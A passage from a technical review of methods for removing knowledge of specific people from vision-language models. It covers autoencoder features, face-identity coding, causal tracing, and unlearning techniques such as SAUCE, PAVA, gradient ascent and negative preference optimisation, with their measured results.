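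Three findings in "Scaling Monosemanticity" suggest that a model often holds information about a person outside any single feature. First, the features left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that remainder could include information about a person. Second, the number of features for one thing depended on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had 11, so switching off one of the 11 would leave ten. Third, the researchers couldn't find features for some of the information the model could produce. Claude could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder.

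A model can hold information about something without having a feature for it, because several general features can together identify it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for "Portuguese", "footballer" and "born in the 1980s" could narrow the possibilities to a handful of men, even though none of these features is about a specific person.

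Their standard for what counted as a person's feature was also fairly loose. In the study's systematic search for features, one that fired on mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would just barely have counted as a feature for Feynman, though one that fired on such physicists in general would not have.

Studies of image encoders have mostly found features for kinds of objects and visible attributes. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) matched features to the words and pictures that activated them most, and found "dog" and "cat" features that responded to photographs, logos and written words. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied an autoencoder to photographs of celebrities, where person features seem likely to appear, but the feature it illustrates responds to blond hair.

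Face recognition systems offer a more demanding test because they are trained to tell individuals apart. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on the embeddings of four such systems and found features for attributes such as baldness. It then pushed embeddings strongly along the direction of one feature at a time and checked whether the system still matched two photographs of the same person. The systems missed 0.20 to 0.33% of true matches before the change, and the most disruptive direction raised this by at most half a percentage point.

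This suggests that identity does not depend on any single feature in these systems, but the experiment could easily have missed a feature for one person. The researchers kept only one photograph of each person when they displayed the faces that most activated a feature, so they would not have noticed a feature that fired for many photographs of the same person. They also searched for attributes they had named in advance. Their test strengthened features instead of removing them, and averaged the result over many people.

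### A face as a point in a shared space

The main alternative to the idea of dedicated units comes from work on monkeys. Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), recorded neurons in parts of the macaque brain that respond to faces. They described each face by 50 numbers, which make it a point in a 50-dimensional space. According to *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, 25 of these numbers describe shape, such as the positions of the eyes and the outline of the head. The other 25 describe appearance, meaning the brightness and texture that remain after a computer has warped every face to the same shape.

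A single cell's firing rate turned out to follow a simple rule, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* states as

$$r=c\cdot f+c_0$$

where f is the list of 50 numbers for the face, c is a fixed list of 50 weights for the cell, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define an axis through the space, and the cell measures how far along that axis a face lies. Two people who look quite different produce the same response if they happen to lie equally far along it. One cell therefore can't identify anyone, but many cells with different axes can fix a face's position, much as several coordinates fix a place on a map. From the activity of 205 neurons, the researchers reconstructed recognisable versions of the faces a monkey had seen, The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* reported.

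The press said the study refuted the idea that single neurons represent single people. In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) called that idea a straw man, since neuroscientists had long proposed that populations of neurons in this part of the brain identify faces together. The faces were also unfamiliar to the monkeys. A shared space can describe unfamiliar faces as easily as familiar ones, but a concept cell for Jennifer Aniston can only form in someone who knows of her.

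The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of processing. *Simple and complex cells revisited* describes this view, in which the visual cortex places a face in a space of features and the hippocampus and nearby regions later turn that position into an abstract concept of a known person. But the two stages are not fully separate. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* reports recordings from 3,173 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus, where concept cells occur. Many of these neurons responded to whole regions of a visual feature space, which means they would fire for anything that looked similar enough.

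CLIP's training favours both shared and person-specific representations. The image encoder has to describe faces it has never encountered, which favours a shared space, but it also has to match the most frequently named faces with their names, which favours dedicated representations for a few people. We would therefore expect roughly what CLIP has, a Trump neuron alongside thousands of people represented by combinations of shared features.

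Newer work on artificial networks suggests that one direction may not be the right unit even for simple visual concepts. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced the single directions of an autoencoder with blocks of several directions that switch on together. Activations can vary continuously within an active block, so the block records both that a concept is present and which version of it appears. They applied the method to DINOv3, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. Its concepts occupied about three dimensions on average, even when each block had room for 16.

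They also re-examined a well-known case in an older image network, where researchers had identified separate neurons for curves at different angles. An ordinary autoencoder had produced a separate feature for each narrow range of angles, but a single block covered the full circle. Fel and colleagues concluded that the separate features were a product of the ordinary autoencoder and that the network itself represented angle as one continuous quantity.

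If this holds for faces, a feature that seems to belong to one person might cover part of a continuous range of similar faces, and a larger autoencoder would divide that range into smaller parts. Fel and colleagues did not test this. Their examples include a rabbit's face, vegetables, shadows and lighting, and DINOv3 was trained without names.

### What each arrangement would mean for removal

Suppose first that an actress has her own feature, which is active for pictures of her and zero for all others. Setting it to zero removes whatever it contributed to the activations for her pictures and leaves the activations for all other pictures unchanged.

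Now suppose that she is a point f in a 50-dimensional space and another woman is a point g. The model can tell them apart because of the distance between them:

$$\lVert f-g\rVert^2=\sum_{k=1}^{50}(f_k-g_k)^2$$

If the differences between people are spread evenly across the 50 dimensions, deleting one dimension removes 2% of the squared distance between any two people, including the actress. She is still easy to recognise from the other 49, and deleting enough dimensions to make her unrecognisable would do the same to everyone else.

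An engineer could instead add a rule that moves any face close to f somewhere else. This would affect her lookalikes but not people with different faces. However, the rule has to contain f in some form to detect faces close to it, so anyone who could inspect the rule might recover a description of her face. Another option is to break only the connection between the point and her name, which would leave the model able to match her photographs.

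### Suppressing features with SAUCE

In *SAUCE*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove concepts from question-answering models by suppressing autoencoder features. They used LLaVA-1.5, which has a CLIP image encoder, and a Llama 3.2 model with a different encoder. For each model, they trained an autoencoder on activations from the second-to-last layer of the image encoder, using ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million photographs of objects and animals. The LLaVA autoencoder expanded 1,024 activations into 65,536 features and took about 54 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor.

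To find the features for a concept c, such as "bird", the researchers compared pictures that contained it with pictures that did not. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, each feature's score was

$$S(i,c)=\frac{\mu(i,D_c)}{\sum_j\mu(j,D_c)}-\frac{\mu(i,D_{nc})}{\sum_j\mu(j,D_{nc})}$$

where μ is the feature's average activation, D_c is the set of pictures with the concept and D_nc the set without it. A feature that accounts for 3% of all activation on bird pictures and 0.1% on the others scores 0.029. Whenever the model processed a picture, the method multiplied the highest-scoring features by −0.5, so an activation of 4 became −2. The decoder then rebuilt the activations from the altered features and passed them on. Turning the features negative pushes the activations away from the concept, which goes further than switching the features off.

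The experiments covered 60 concepts: 20 objects and ten each of sports, colours, emotions and materials. None was a named person, although the paper cites privacy as one reason for the work. The table compares the results for LLaVA with those of the best competing method. All the competing methods retrained the model's weights.

| Measure (LLaVA-1.5) | SAUCE, objects and sports | Best other method | SAUCE, colours, emotions and materials | Best other method |
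|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from descriptions | 86.3% | 74.6% | 83.1% | 61.3% |
| Concept denied in direct questions | 91.5% | 79.7% | 87.4% | 64.6% |
| Other concepts of the same kind kept | 90.6% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

Li and colleagues' figures show that the models kept between 83 and 93% of the other concepts of the same kind, depending on the model and the task, although they state that only the target concepts were forgotten. The autoencoder may cause part of the loss of other concepts. The model continues with the rebuilt activations, so anything the autoencoder fails to reproduce is lost for every picture. Adding the missing part back would repair this damage, but might also bring back traces of the target concept.

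The altered models often substituted something false for the suppressed concept. After the researchers suppressed "bird", LLaVA described a bird on a branch as a large red and black cat. With "volleyball" suppressed, it placed a volleyball player on a tennis court. Such errors may be harmless for objects, and Li and colleagues prefer them to a refusal to describe the picture. With people, though, the model could confidently label a photograph of one woman with another woman's name.

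An autoencoder also works only with the encoder it was trained on. It transferred well to a larger LLaVA model with the same image encoder. In LLaVA-1.6, which processes images at a higher resolution, retention of other concepts of the same kind fell to 51.8%, and the score on a test of general ability fell to 40.7%. To test robustness, the researchers translated the questions into Chinese and stored the model's weights at lower precision. The success rate on direct questions dropped by about five points, compared with more than ten for two of the methods that retrained the model.

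SAUCE is suppression in the terms used here, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and anyone who has them can run the model without the autoencoder and get the concept back. Pruning the neurons that carry a concept would at least change the weights. SAUCE also acts at a single layer, so it could miss some of the routes from image encoder to decoder in a model like Qwen3-VL.

Removing a person with SAUCE would probably be harder than removing a concept such as "bird". Faces resemble one another more than boats resemble cats, and the method did more damage to neighbouring concepts when it removed colours, emotions and materials. Comparing photographs of one blond actress with photographs of other people might select the feature for blond hair, and suppressing that feature would affect how the model represents every blond person.

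The autoencoder might also contain no feature for her. Templeton and colleagues found that an autoencoder with N live features becomes likely to include a concept once the concept occurs about once in every N tokens. If a similar rule held for images, an autoencoder would need roughly 16 million live features to be likely to include a person who appears in 25 of 400 million images. That is about 250 times as many as SAUCE used for LLaVA. Yet Hintersdorf and colleagues could detect more than half of the people who appeared that often in CLIP's training data.

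The people in this evidence are mostly famous. The patients in the brain recordings saw pictures of film stars and politicians, the person neurons in CLIP respond to figures such as Trump and Hitler, and the person features in Claude represent historically important people. Famous people are the most likely to have their own neuron or feature. A model that has learned to recognise a private individual is more likely to represent them as a combination of features shared with many other people, in which case an engineer would have no single feature to switch off.

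## Where in the network is knowledge about a person stored?

A model asked "Where does this person live?" about a photograph has to recognise the person and then recall the fact. If the question gives the person's name, the model only has to recall the fact. A removal method can target either step, so it matters where in the network each one happens.

Most research on these two steps examines the decoder, which is a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that many of these studies use). At every layer, the decoder holds one list of activations for each position, which is either a patch of the picture or a token of the text. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, for example from the picture to the end of the question, where the answer begins. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position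 separately.

### Answering from a picture and from a name

Cohen and colleagues, in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured how much worse models answer the same factual questions about a subject when given its picture instead of its name. They collected pictures of 15,395 well-known subjects, about 64% of them celebrities and the rest landmarks, paintings and logos. They tested each model only on subjects it had correctly named from the picture, so a failure to recognise the subject could not explain the difference.

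LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 925 subjects. On average, it answered 45.3% of the questions about a subject correctly when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture. The gap was 12.1 percentage points for a LLaVA model with 34 billion weights and 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL. When asked for the subject's spouse or parent, the models often gave the subject's own name. The researchers suspected that recognition used so many layers that too few were left for recall.

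To find out when recognition finishes, researchers ran LLaVA on one picture and, at a chosen layer, replaced the activations at the image positions with those from a picture of someone or something else. When they did this at any layer up to 14, the model always named the new subject. It switched to naming the original subject only when they made the replacement around layer 20, which means that the decisive information had left the image positions by then.

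But late recognition can't be the whole explanation. In two other LLaVA models, the researchers selected subjects that the model could still identify with its image activations frozen from one of the first five layers onwards. These subjects should have had a smaller gap, since more layers were left for recall. Their gap was slightly larger, at 18.2 points against 15.4 in one model and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other.

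*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models and found that 11 answered less accurately from pictures than from names. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19% from pictures, while the language model it was built from scored 30% from names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on images and text together, scored 28% from pictures and 30% from names. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% in both cases.

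Earlier work on language models had found that MLPs in the early layers take in a subject's name and produce facts about the subject. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether these MLPs could do the same with a picture. They trained simple classifiers to identify a picture's subject from each layer's activations. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle layers, which come after the MLPs that would have recalled the facts. In Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma, they did well from the early layers.

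The researchers then took questions that the LLaVA models answered incorrectly from the picture but the original language models answered correctly from the name. Copying the early MLP outputs from the language model into the LLaVA model corrected 35% of these answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions.

Asking a model to reason in writing before answering also helped in most cases. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 28% to 43%, perhaps because the model could write down the person's name and then use it to recall facts. A removal test that allows only short, direct answers could therefore miss facts the model can still retrieve.

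### Whether recognition or recall fails more often

The 2026 study *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* attributed about three-quarters of wrong answers to recognition. It tested models that reason before answering, and used another model to read their reasoning and check which subject they had identified. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) found that missing facts were a more common problem than failed recognition. It tested four open models on questions from Cohen and colleagues' collection, leaving out any that a model could answer without the picture. Recognition failed in 9 to 23% of cases, depending on the model. In about 37%, the model recognised the subject but could not answer even when given the name. In another 14 to 21%, it could answer only when given the name.

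The two studies used different questions and models, and also different standards for recognition. Vo and colleagues asked the model whether the picture showed a particular subject, and counted the subject as recognized only if the model said yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. This is easier than producing the name unaided. A model might fail to name a woman in a photograph but still confirm her name when someone suggests it, so a removal test should test both abilities.

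When a model reasons before answering, recognition can also depend on which details it picks out. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* tests this on pictures that a model had identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. The researchers inserted a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, into the reasoning from a failed attempt. This raised the success rate by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points.

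### Tracing the path from a face to an answer

*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests to find where the decoder stores facts about people, then builds a removal method on the results. The people came from a benchmark with 500 invented profiles and computer-generated faces, introduced in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024). Ko and colleagues taught existing models about these people by fine-tuning (training an already trained model further).

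The researchers first used causal tracing. In a clean run, the model is given a question with the right person's face and answers correctly. In a corrupted run, it is given the same question with someone else's face, and the right answer becomes unlikely. A restored run repeats the corrupted run, but the researchers copy in the activations from one part of one layer of the clean run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that part carried information about who the person was.

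They scored each run by the log-probability of the full correct answer:

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t},I,q)$$

Here I is the picture, q is the question, and a_t is the t-th token of the answer. The indirect effect of a component m (the attention or the MLP, for example) at layer ℓ and a group of positions g is

$$\mathrm{IE}_{m,\ell,g}=S^{\text{restored}}_{m,\ell,g}-S^{\text{corrupted}}$$

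If the corrupted run scores −9 and restoring one MLP's output raises the score to −5, the indirect effect is 4. To trace questions that name the person instead of showing their face, the researchers swapped the name.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect in layers 0 to 5 for names and in layers 7 to 12 for faces. Both effects were strongest at the positions holding the name or the picture. Ko and colleagues suggest that names act earlier because their spelling is enough, whereas the decoder must combine information from many patches to recognise a face. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers at the last position before the answer, where it gathers the information needed to generate the answer. Two Qwen models showed the same overall pattern.

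Earlier researchers usually corrupted the input by adding random noise. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this worked badly for pictures. LLaVA represents a picture with 576 tokens, and adding noise to all of them disturbed the model so much that restoring a few activations rarely brought the answer back. Swapping in another face instead gives the model a normal picture to process. Using their own adaptation of the method on ordinary visual questions, Basu and colleagues also found the strongest effects in LLaVA's early and middle layers.

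### Transplanting the weights

A layer can matter in causal tracing without storing anything, because it may only pass on information from elsewhere. Ko and colleagues' second test therefore moved weights instead of activations. They started with the model as it was before fine-tuning, when it had no knowledge of the invented people, and copied in weights from the fine-tuned version. They copied the MLP weights, the attention weights or both, from the first layer up to layer N. The gain was

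$$\Delta(m,N)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[S_{\theta_{\mathrm{tr}}(m,N)}-S_{\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big]$$

where θ_pre is the model before fine-tuning, θ_tr is the same model with the transplanted weights, m is the type of weights, and the average runs over questions in the forget set D_f.

Transplanting only the MLP weights produced about 80% of the gain from transplanting both the MLP and attention weights, and transplanting only the attention weights produced 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two types of weights can partly substitute for each other. The MLPs in layers 8 to 15 contributed most, and these layers overlap with the range that causal tracing had found for faces. The researchers concluded that the facts are stored mainly in these MLPs.

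If attention weights alone can restore more than half of the effect, a removal method that changes only MLPs may leave much of the knowledge about a person in place.

Ko and colleagues based this test on a technique from *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025). In that study, researchers fine-tuned language models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films, then switched between the original and fine-tuned weights at different points in a sentence. The models retrieved the new facts while processing the first actor's name and at the last position before the answer. In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights at either place alone was enough for recall. When the researchers used them everywhere except these two places, the models recalled almost none of the new facts.

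Nief and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same kinds of sentences without the facts they were testing, which let them separate the facts from the form of the answers. The positions that attention read from mostly reflected the form, while the facts depended on the late MLPs and on the matrix that processes attention's output. Ko and colleagues compared their transplants with a model that had no fine-tuning, so their gains include anything the model learned in fine-tuning about how such answers are worded. The 80% and 58% may therefore overstate how much knowledge about particular people each set of weights holds.

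### Overlap with ordinary vision

The third test asked which parts of the model could change without damaging its ability to describe pictures. For each person i, Ko and colleagues used two kinds of questions about the same photograph. Some needed stored knowledge, such as where the person lives, and others needed only the picture, such as the colour of the person's hair. They measured how sensitive the answers were to each weight θ_j:

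$$F_{i,j}^{(c)}=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q_i^{(c)}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here c is the kind of question and Q is the set of such questions. This quantity is an estimate of Fisher information, and a large value means that a small change to the weight would noticeably change the score. The overlap for a module M is the cosine between its two lists of sensitivities:

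$$\rho_i(M)=\cos\big(F_{i,M}^{(\text{knowledge})},F_{i,M}^{(\text{visual})}\big)$$

Suppose a module has three weights. If their sensitivities are (9, 1, 0) for knowledge and (0, 1, 9) for vision, the overlap is 0.01, and an engineer could change the first weight with little effect on vision. If the vision sensitivities were (8, 2, 0) instead, the overlap would be 0.99, and almost any useful change would affect both.

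Knowledge about a person overlapped most with vision in the image encoder and the projector, less in the decoder's attention, and least in its MLPs. The test does not compare one person with another, so an edit could leave the model able to describe hair and clothing while damaging what it has learned about other people.

### Removing people with PAVA

Ko and colleagues called their removal method Pathway-Aware Visual-attribute Anchoring, or PAVA. Unlike many other methods, it needs no retain set. A developer may no longer have suitable data when a removal request arrives, and keeping other people's data for this purpose creates its own privacy problem.

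PAVA ranks the decoder's MLP layers by their indirect effect for faces, leaves out layers 0 and 1, and selects a quarter of the total number of layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these are layers 7 to 13. Training then changes only the selected MLPs, using two objectives:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{NPO}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{VAA}}$$

The first uses negative preference optimisation, which makes the model's original answers about the person less likely. The second, the visual-attribute anchor, trains the model to keep the answers it gave before the removal to questions about hair, clothing and background in the same photographs. The researchers set the anchor's weight, λ, to 3.

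The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions asked with a picture, before and after removing 5% or 10% of the 500 people.

| Model | People removed | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5% | 84% → 36% | 83.4% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10% | 89% → 73% | 82.9% → 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% | 72% → 46% | 71.1% → 63.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% | 75% → 58% | 70.2% → 60.9% |
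| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5% | 80% → 62% | 82.7% → 75.1% |

The first row shows the best result. When the researchers applied negative preference optimisation to the whole language model instead, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 60% of questions about forgotten people and 73.5% of those about retained people. PAVA therefore removed more knowledge of the forgotten people and slightly less knowledge of the retained people. A method that also trained on a retain set reached 54% and 87.9%, so it preserved knowledge of the retained people better than PAVA but removed less about the forgotten people. PAVA was much less effective when the researchers removed 50 people from the same model instead of 25.

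The 36% is also a rough figure. The benchmark's totals imply two open-ended picture questions per person, or about 50 for the 25 forgotten people, so 36% would be 18 correct answers. With a sample that small, the plausible range is about 24 to 50%, and all the results come from a single training run. The model that judged the answers also accepted any that shared a specific fact with the truth, such as "New Zealand" for someone born in Wellington. Some of the remaining correct answers may therefore be guesses. Testing a model that had never learned about these people would have shown how many, but the comparison didn't include one.

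After the removal, 98% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers about forgotten people were still of the right type, such as a city when the question was where someone lives. Ko and colleagues count this as a success because the model still answers fluently without revealing the fact. If the person were real, the model would often be stating something false about them.

These scores cover only questions with a picture. Since names take effect in earlier layers than faces, an edit aimed at faces may leave the facts available by name. The researchers tested a two-stage removal on LLaVA, first for questions with a name and then for questions with a picture, changing different MLPs in each stage. Correct picture-based answers about people the model was meant to forget fell from 72% to 38%, while correct name-based answers about people it was meant to remember fell only from 36% to 34%. When the researchers instead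 changed the whole decoder in both stages, the first figure fell only to 64% and the second fell to 18%.

Ko and colleagues also retrained the edited Qwen2.5-VL on some of the forgotten people and tested it on the rest. Correct answers about the rest rose by 2.3 points on average, compared with 8.7 points when negative preference optimisation on the whole language model had been used for the forgetting. They acknowledge that this does not prove the facts are gone.

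### Why the best place to edit may be elsewhere

PAVA is based on the assumption that causal tracing identifies good layers to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found little support for this assumption in language models. They edited GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using ROME, which replaces a fact by changing a single MLP layer. For example, ROME could make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. For each of 652 facts, they traced which layers carried the fact and measured how well edits worked at different layers.

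The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change. The researchers also tried to erase facts by making the true answer less likely, which is closer to what PAVA does. Across all the editing tasks and methods they tried, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation beyond what the layer explained.

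They suggested that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Tracing located many facts in layers 16 to 20, yet ROME could change the model's output by editing much earlier layers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact, and the original information may still be present elsewhere in the weights. Such an edit could be suppression, as this report uses the term, even if it changes the weights permanently.

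Ko and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for adding the weight transplant and the Fisher test. They also tried other layers directly, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the forgetting objective without the anchor:

| Part of the decoder changed | Correct, forgotten people | Correct, retained people |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs with the highest indirect effect | 50% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with middling indirect effect | 66% | 72.3% |
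| MLPs with the lowest indirect effect | 16% | 17.2% |
| Randomly chosen MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention layers around its peak effect | 74% | 76.5% |

Changing the MLPs with the highest indirect effect gave the best balance between removing the target person and preserving knowledge of others. Changing the lowest-ranked or random MLPs badly damaged the model's knowledge of everyone, though gentler training might have avoided this. Attention also had a strong peak in causal tracing, but changing it removed little, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' warning that causal tracing may not show where to edit a model.

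The comparison supports the choice of layers but does not show that tracing was needed to find them. Hase and colleagues had already found that always editing an early-to-middle MLP worked better than using tracing to choose the layer for each fact, and PAVA's layers are in roughly that region. A better control would be a block of neighbouring MLPs in the same region, chosen without tracing.

The chosen layers also hardly depend on who the person is. When Ko and colleagues repeated the tracing on four other groups of 25 people, they found the same seven layers for three groups, and the fourth differed by one layer. Tracing therefore seems to locate a stage of processing that the model uses for everyone. Within those layers, facts about different people may share many weights, which could explain why PAVA also damaged knowledge about other people that it was meant to keep.

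### Would this hold for people learned in pretraining?

The people PAVA removed were all invented. The benchmark includes 153 real celebrities, but only to check that removing invented people leaves knowledge of real ones intact. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that each invented person comes with a tidy profile, whereas a deployed model may have learned about a real person from many overlapping sources. Facts about invented people may therefore be easier to locate.

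The way the researchers taught the models about the people could also have influenced where the facts were stored. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to chosen parts of the model. Their appendix specifies which parts the removal methods changed, but not which parts this initial training changed. The transplant results imply that it changed both the attention and the MLPs in the decoder. If the image encoder and projector stayed fixed, the new knowledge could only have gone into the decoder.

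For real celebrities, some of the knowledge is probably in the encoder. LLaVA-1.5's encoder comes from CLIP, which can name many famous faces without a decoder. Fine-tuning on the benchmark also pairs a face directly with facts such as a home town. In ordinary training, the face and the biography often come from separate data, so the model has to combine them when it answers.

Results from LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that this difference may matter. Venhoff and colleagues found that recalling facts the model had learned before any such fine-tuning depended on the middle and late layers at the last position before the answer, while the MLPs at the image positions contributed little. Ko and colleagues found that MLPs at the image positions had a strong effect for the invented people. The two groups used different tracing methods, which may explain part of the disagreement, but fine-tuning may also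 have created a more direct route from a face to the facts about that person.

Nief and colleagues give some reason to expect weaker results outside such controlled data. They got similar results for real and invented actors when all the training sentences followed templates. When they fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles about recent films instead, the same two places still accounted for nearly all the recall, but each was less effective on its own.

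Researchers can't easily repeat the weight transplant for a real celebrity, because it needs a version of the model that never learned about that person, and they would have to train that version from scratch. Causal tracing and the Fisher test don't need such a model, so researchers could run them on celebrities that an existing model already recognises.

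## How can a person be removed from a model that answers questions?

PAVA trains a few chosen layers of the decoder until the model is unlikely to answer with a person's details. Other methods for question-answering models differ mainly in how much of the model they change. The crudest ones update the whole model to increase its error on the data to be forgotten.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer to each question, and gradient ascent lowers it. If π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y to an input x (here a photograph with a question), gradient ascent changes the weights to reduce

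$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where D_f is the forget set. The method needs no other data.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model treated this way soon produces gibberish, a failure they called catastrophic collapse. Part of the cause is that the logarithm has no lower limit. It falls to about −7 when the answer has a probability of one in a thousand and to about −14 at one in a million, so there is always further to go. The push on the weights also fails to weaken once the answer has gone. In a simple classifier that scores answer l by multiplying the input by a list of weights θ_l, the gradient is

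$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\log p_l=(1-p_l)\,x$$

The factor in front of x is 0.1 when the answer's probability is 0.9, and 0.999 when it is 0.001. The push is therefore about ten times stronger after the answer has become improbable than it was at the start. In a large network, the push keeps changing weights that other answers also depend on.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 language model that had learned about 200 invented authors. When they removed 1% of the authors, the model at the sixth training step was closest to one retrained without those authors, but it then quickly drifted away. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied between cases with no clear pattern.

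Gradient ascent can also suppress the wrong words. In *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined how it changed LLaVA's answer that someone was born in Copenhagen. Afterwards the model was most likely to begin with "This am", while the tokens that spell "Copenhagen" tended to survive. The loss treats every token of the answer alike, so it penalizes the grammatical words as heavily as the private fact.

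Researchers usually add a second term to hold the rest of the model in place. Gradient difference keeps training on the right answers in a retain set D_r:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GD}}=\mathbb E_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

A KL penalty instead holds the model to its old predictions, right or wrong:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb E_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

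Here π_ref is the original model, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ.

Either term can undo some of the forgetting. In *Single Image Unlearning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to make LLaVA stop recognising Donald Trump. Plain gradient ascent cut the model's average score on eight tests of general ability to 9.0, and most of the model's output was blank or repetitive. With a KL penalty, the average was 60.0, but the model passed their test for forgetting Trump on only 33% of new photographs. It sometimes withheld his name and then answered questions about him correctly.

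### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative makes the push fade as the answer disappears. They adapted it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse one. Let r be the probability of the answer now, divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

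where β is a positive constant. Differentiating the expression inside the average with respect to log r gives

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

Since the original model stays fixed, any change in log r is a change in log π_θ. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb E_{D_f}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

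This is the gradient of plain gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. The weight starts at 1, when r = 1. Once the answer is a hundred times less likely, the weight has dropped to about 0.02 if β is 1, but only to about 0.77 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and the method approaches gradient ascent.

A small β still affects long answers, because r is calculated over the whole answer. If each of 20 tokens becomes ten times less likely, r is 10⁻²⁰, and the weight is about 0.02 even when β is 0.1.

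For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under their method, negative preference optimisation. In the experiment with invented authors, they removed 10% of these authors from the model and compared the result statistically with a retrained model. Only negative preference optimisation with a retain loss passed that comparison while preserving most of the model's general ability. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. The researchers guessed that the retain loss preserves the usual sentence patterns while the other term removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers like those of a model that never learned them.

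The method has not always worked as well on vision-language models. In *AIM*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied it without a retain set to remove 10% of the invented people in MLLMU-Bench, the collection of 500 profiles that Ko and colleagues also used. After a single pass over the forget set, LLaVA scored zero on forgotten people, retained people and celebrities. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on retained people fell from 68.7% to zero, compared with 33.8% after plain gradient ascent. Ko and colleagues got usable results with the same loss on Qwen2.5-VL, also without a retain set, so the fading weight evidently can't make up for a badly chosen learning rate or number of steps.

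### Single Image Unlearning

Li and colleagues' own method uses ordinary gradient descent to train the model to give a false name for the person being removed. The idea came from a test in which they showed LLaVA 190 private photographs of people who could not have been in its training data. LLaVA gave vague or wrong answers such as "man", "woman" or "John", and they reasoned that a model which had forgotten Trump should respond to pictures of him in the same way.

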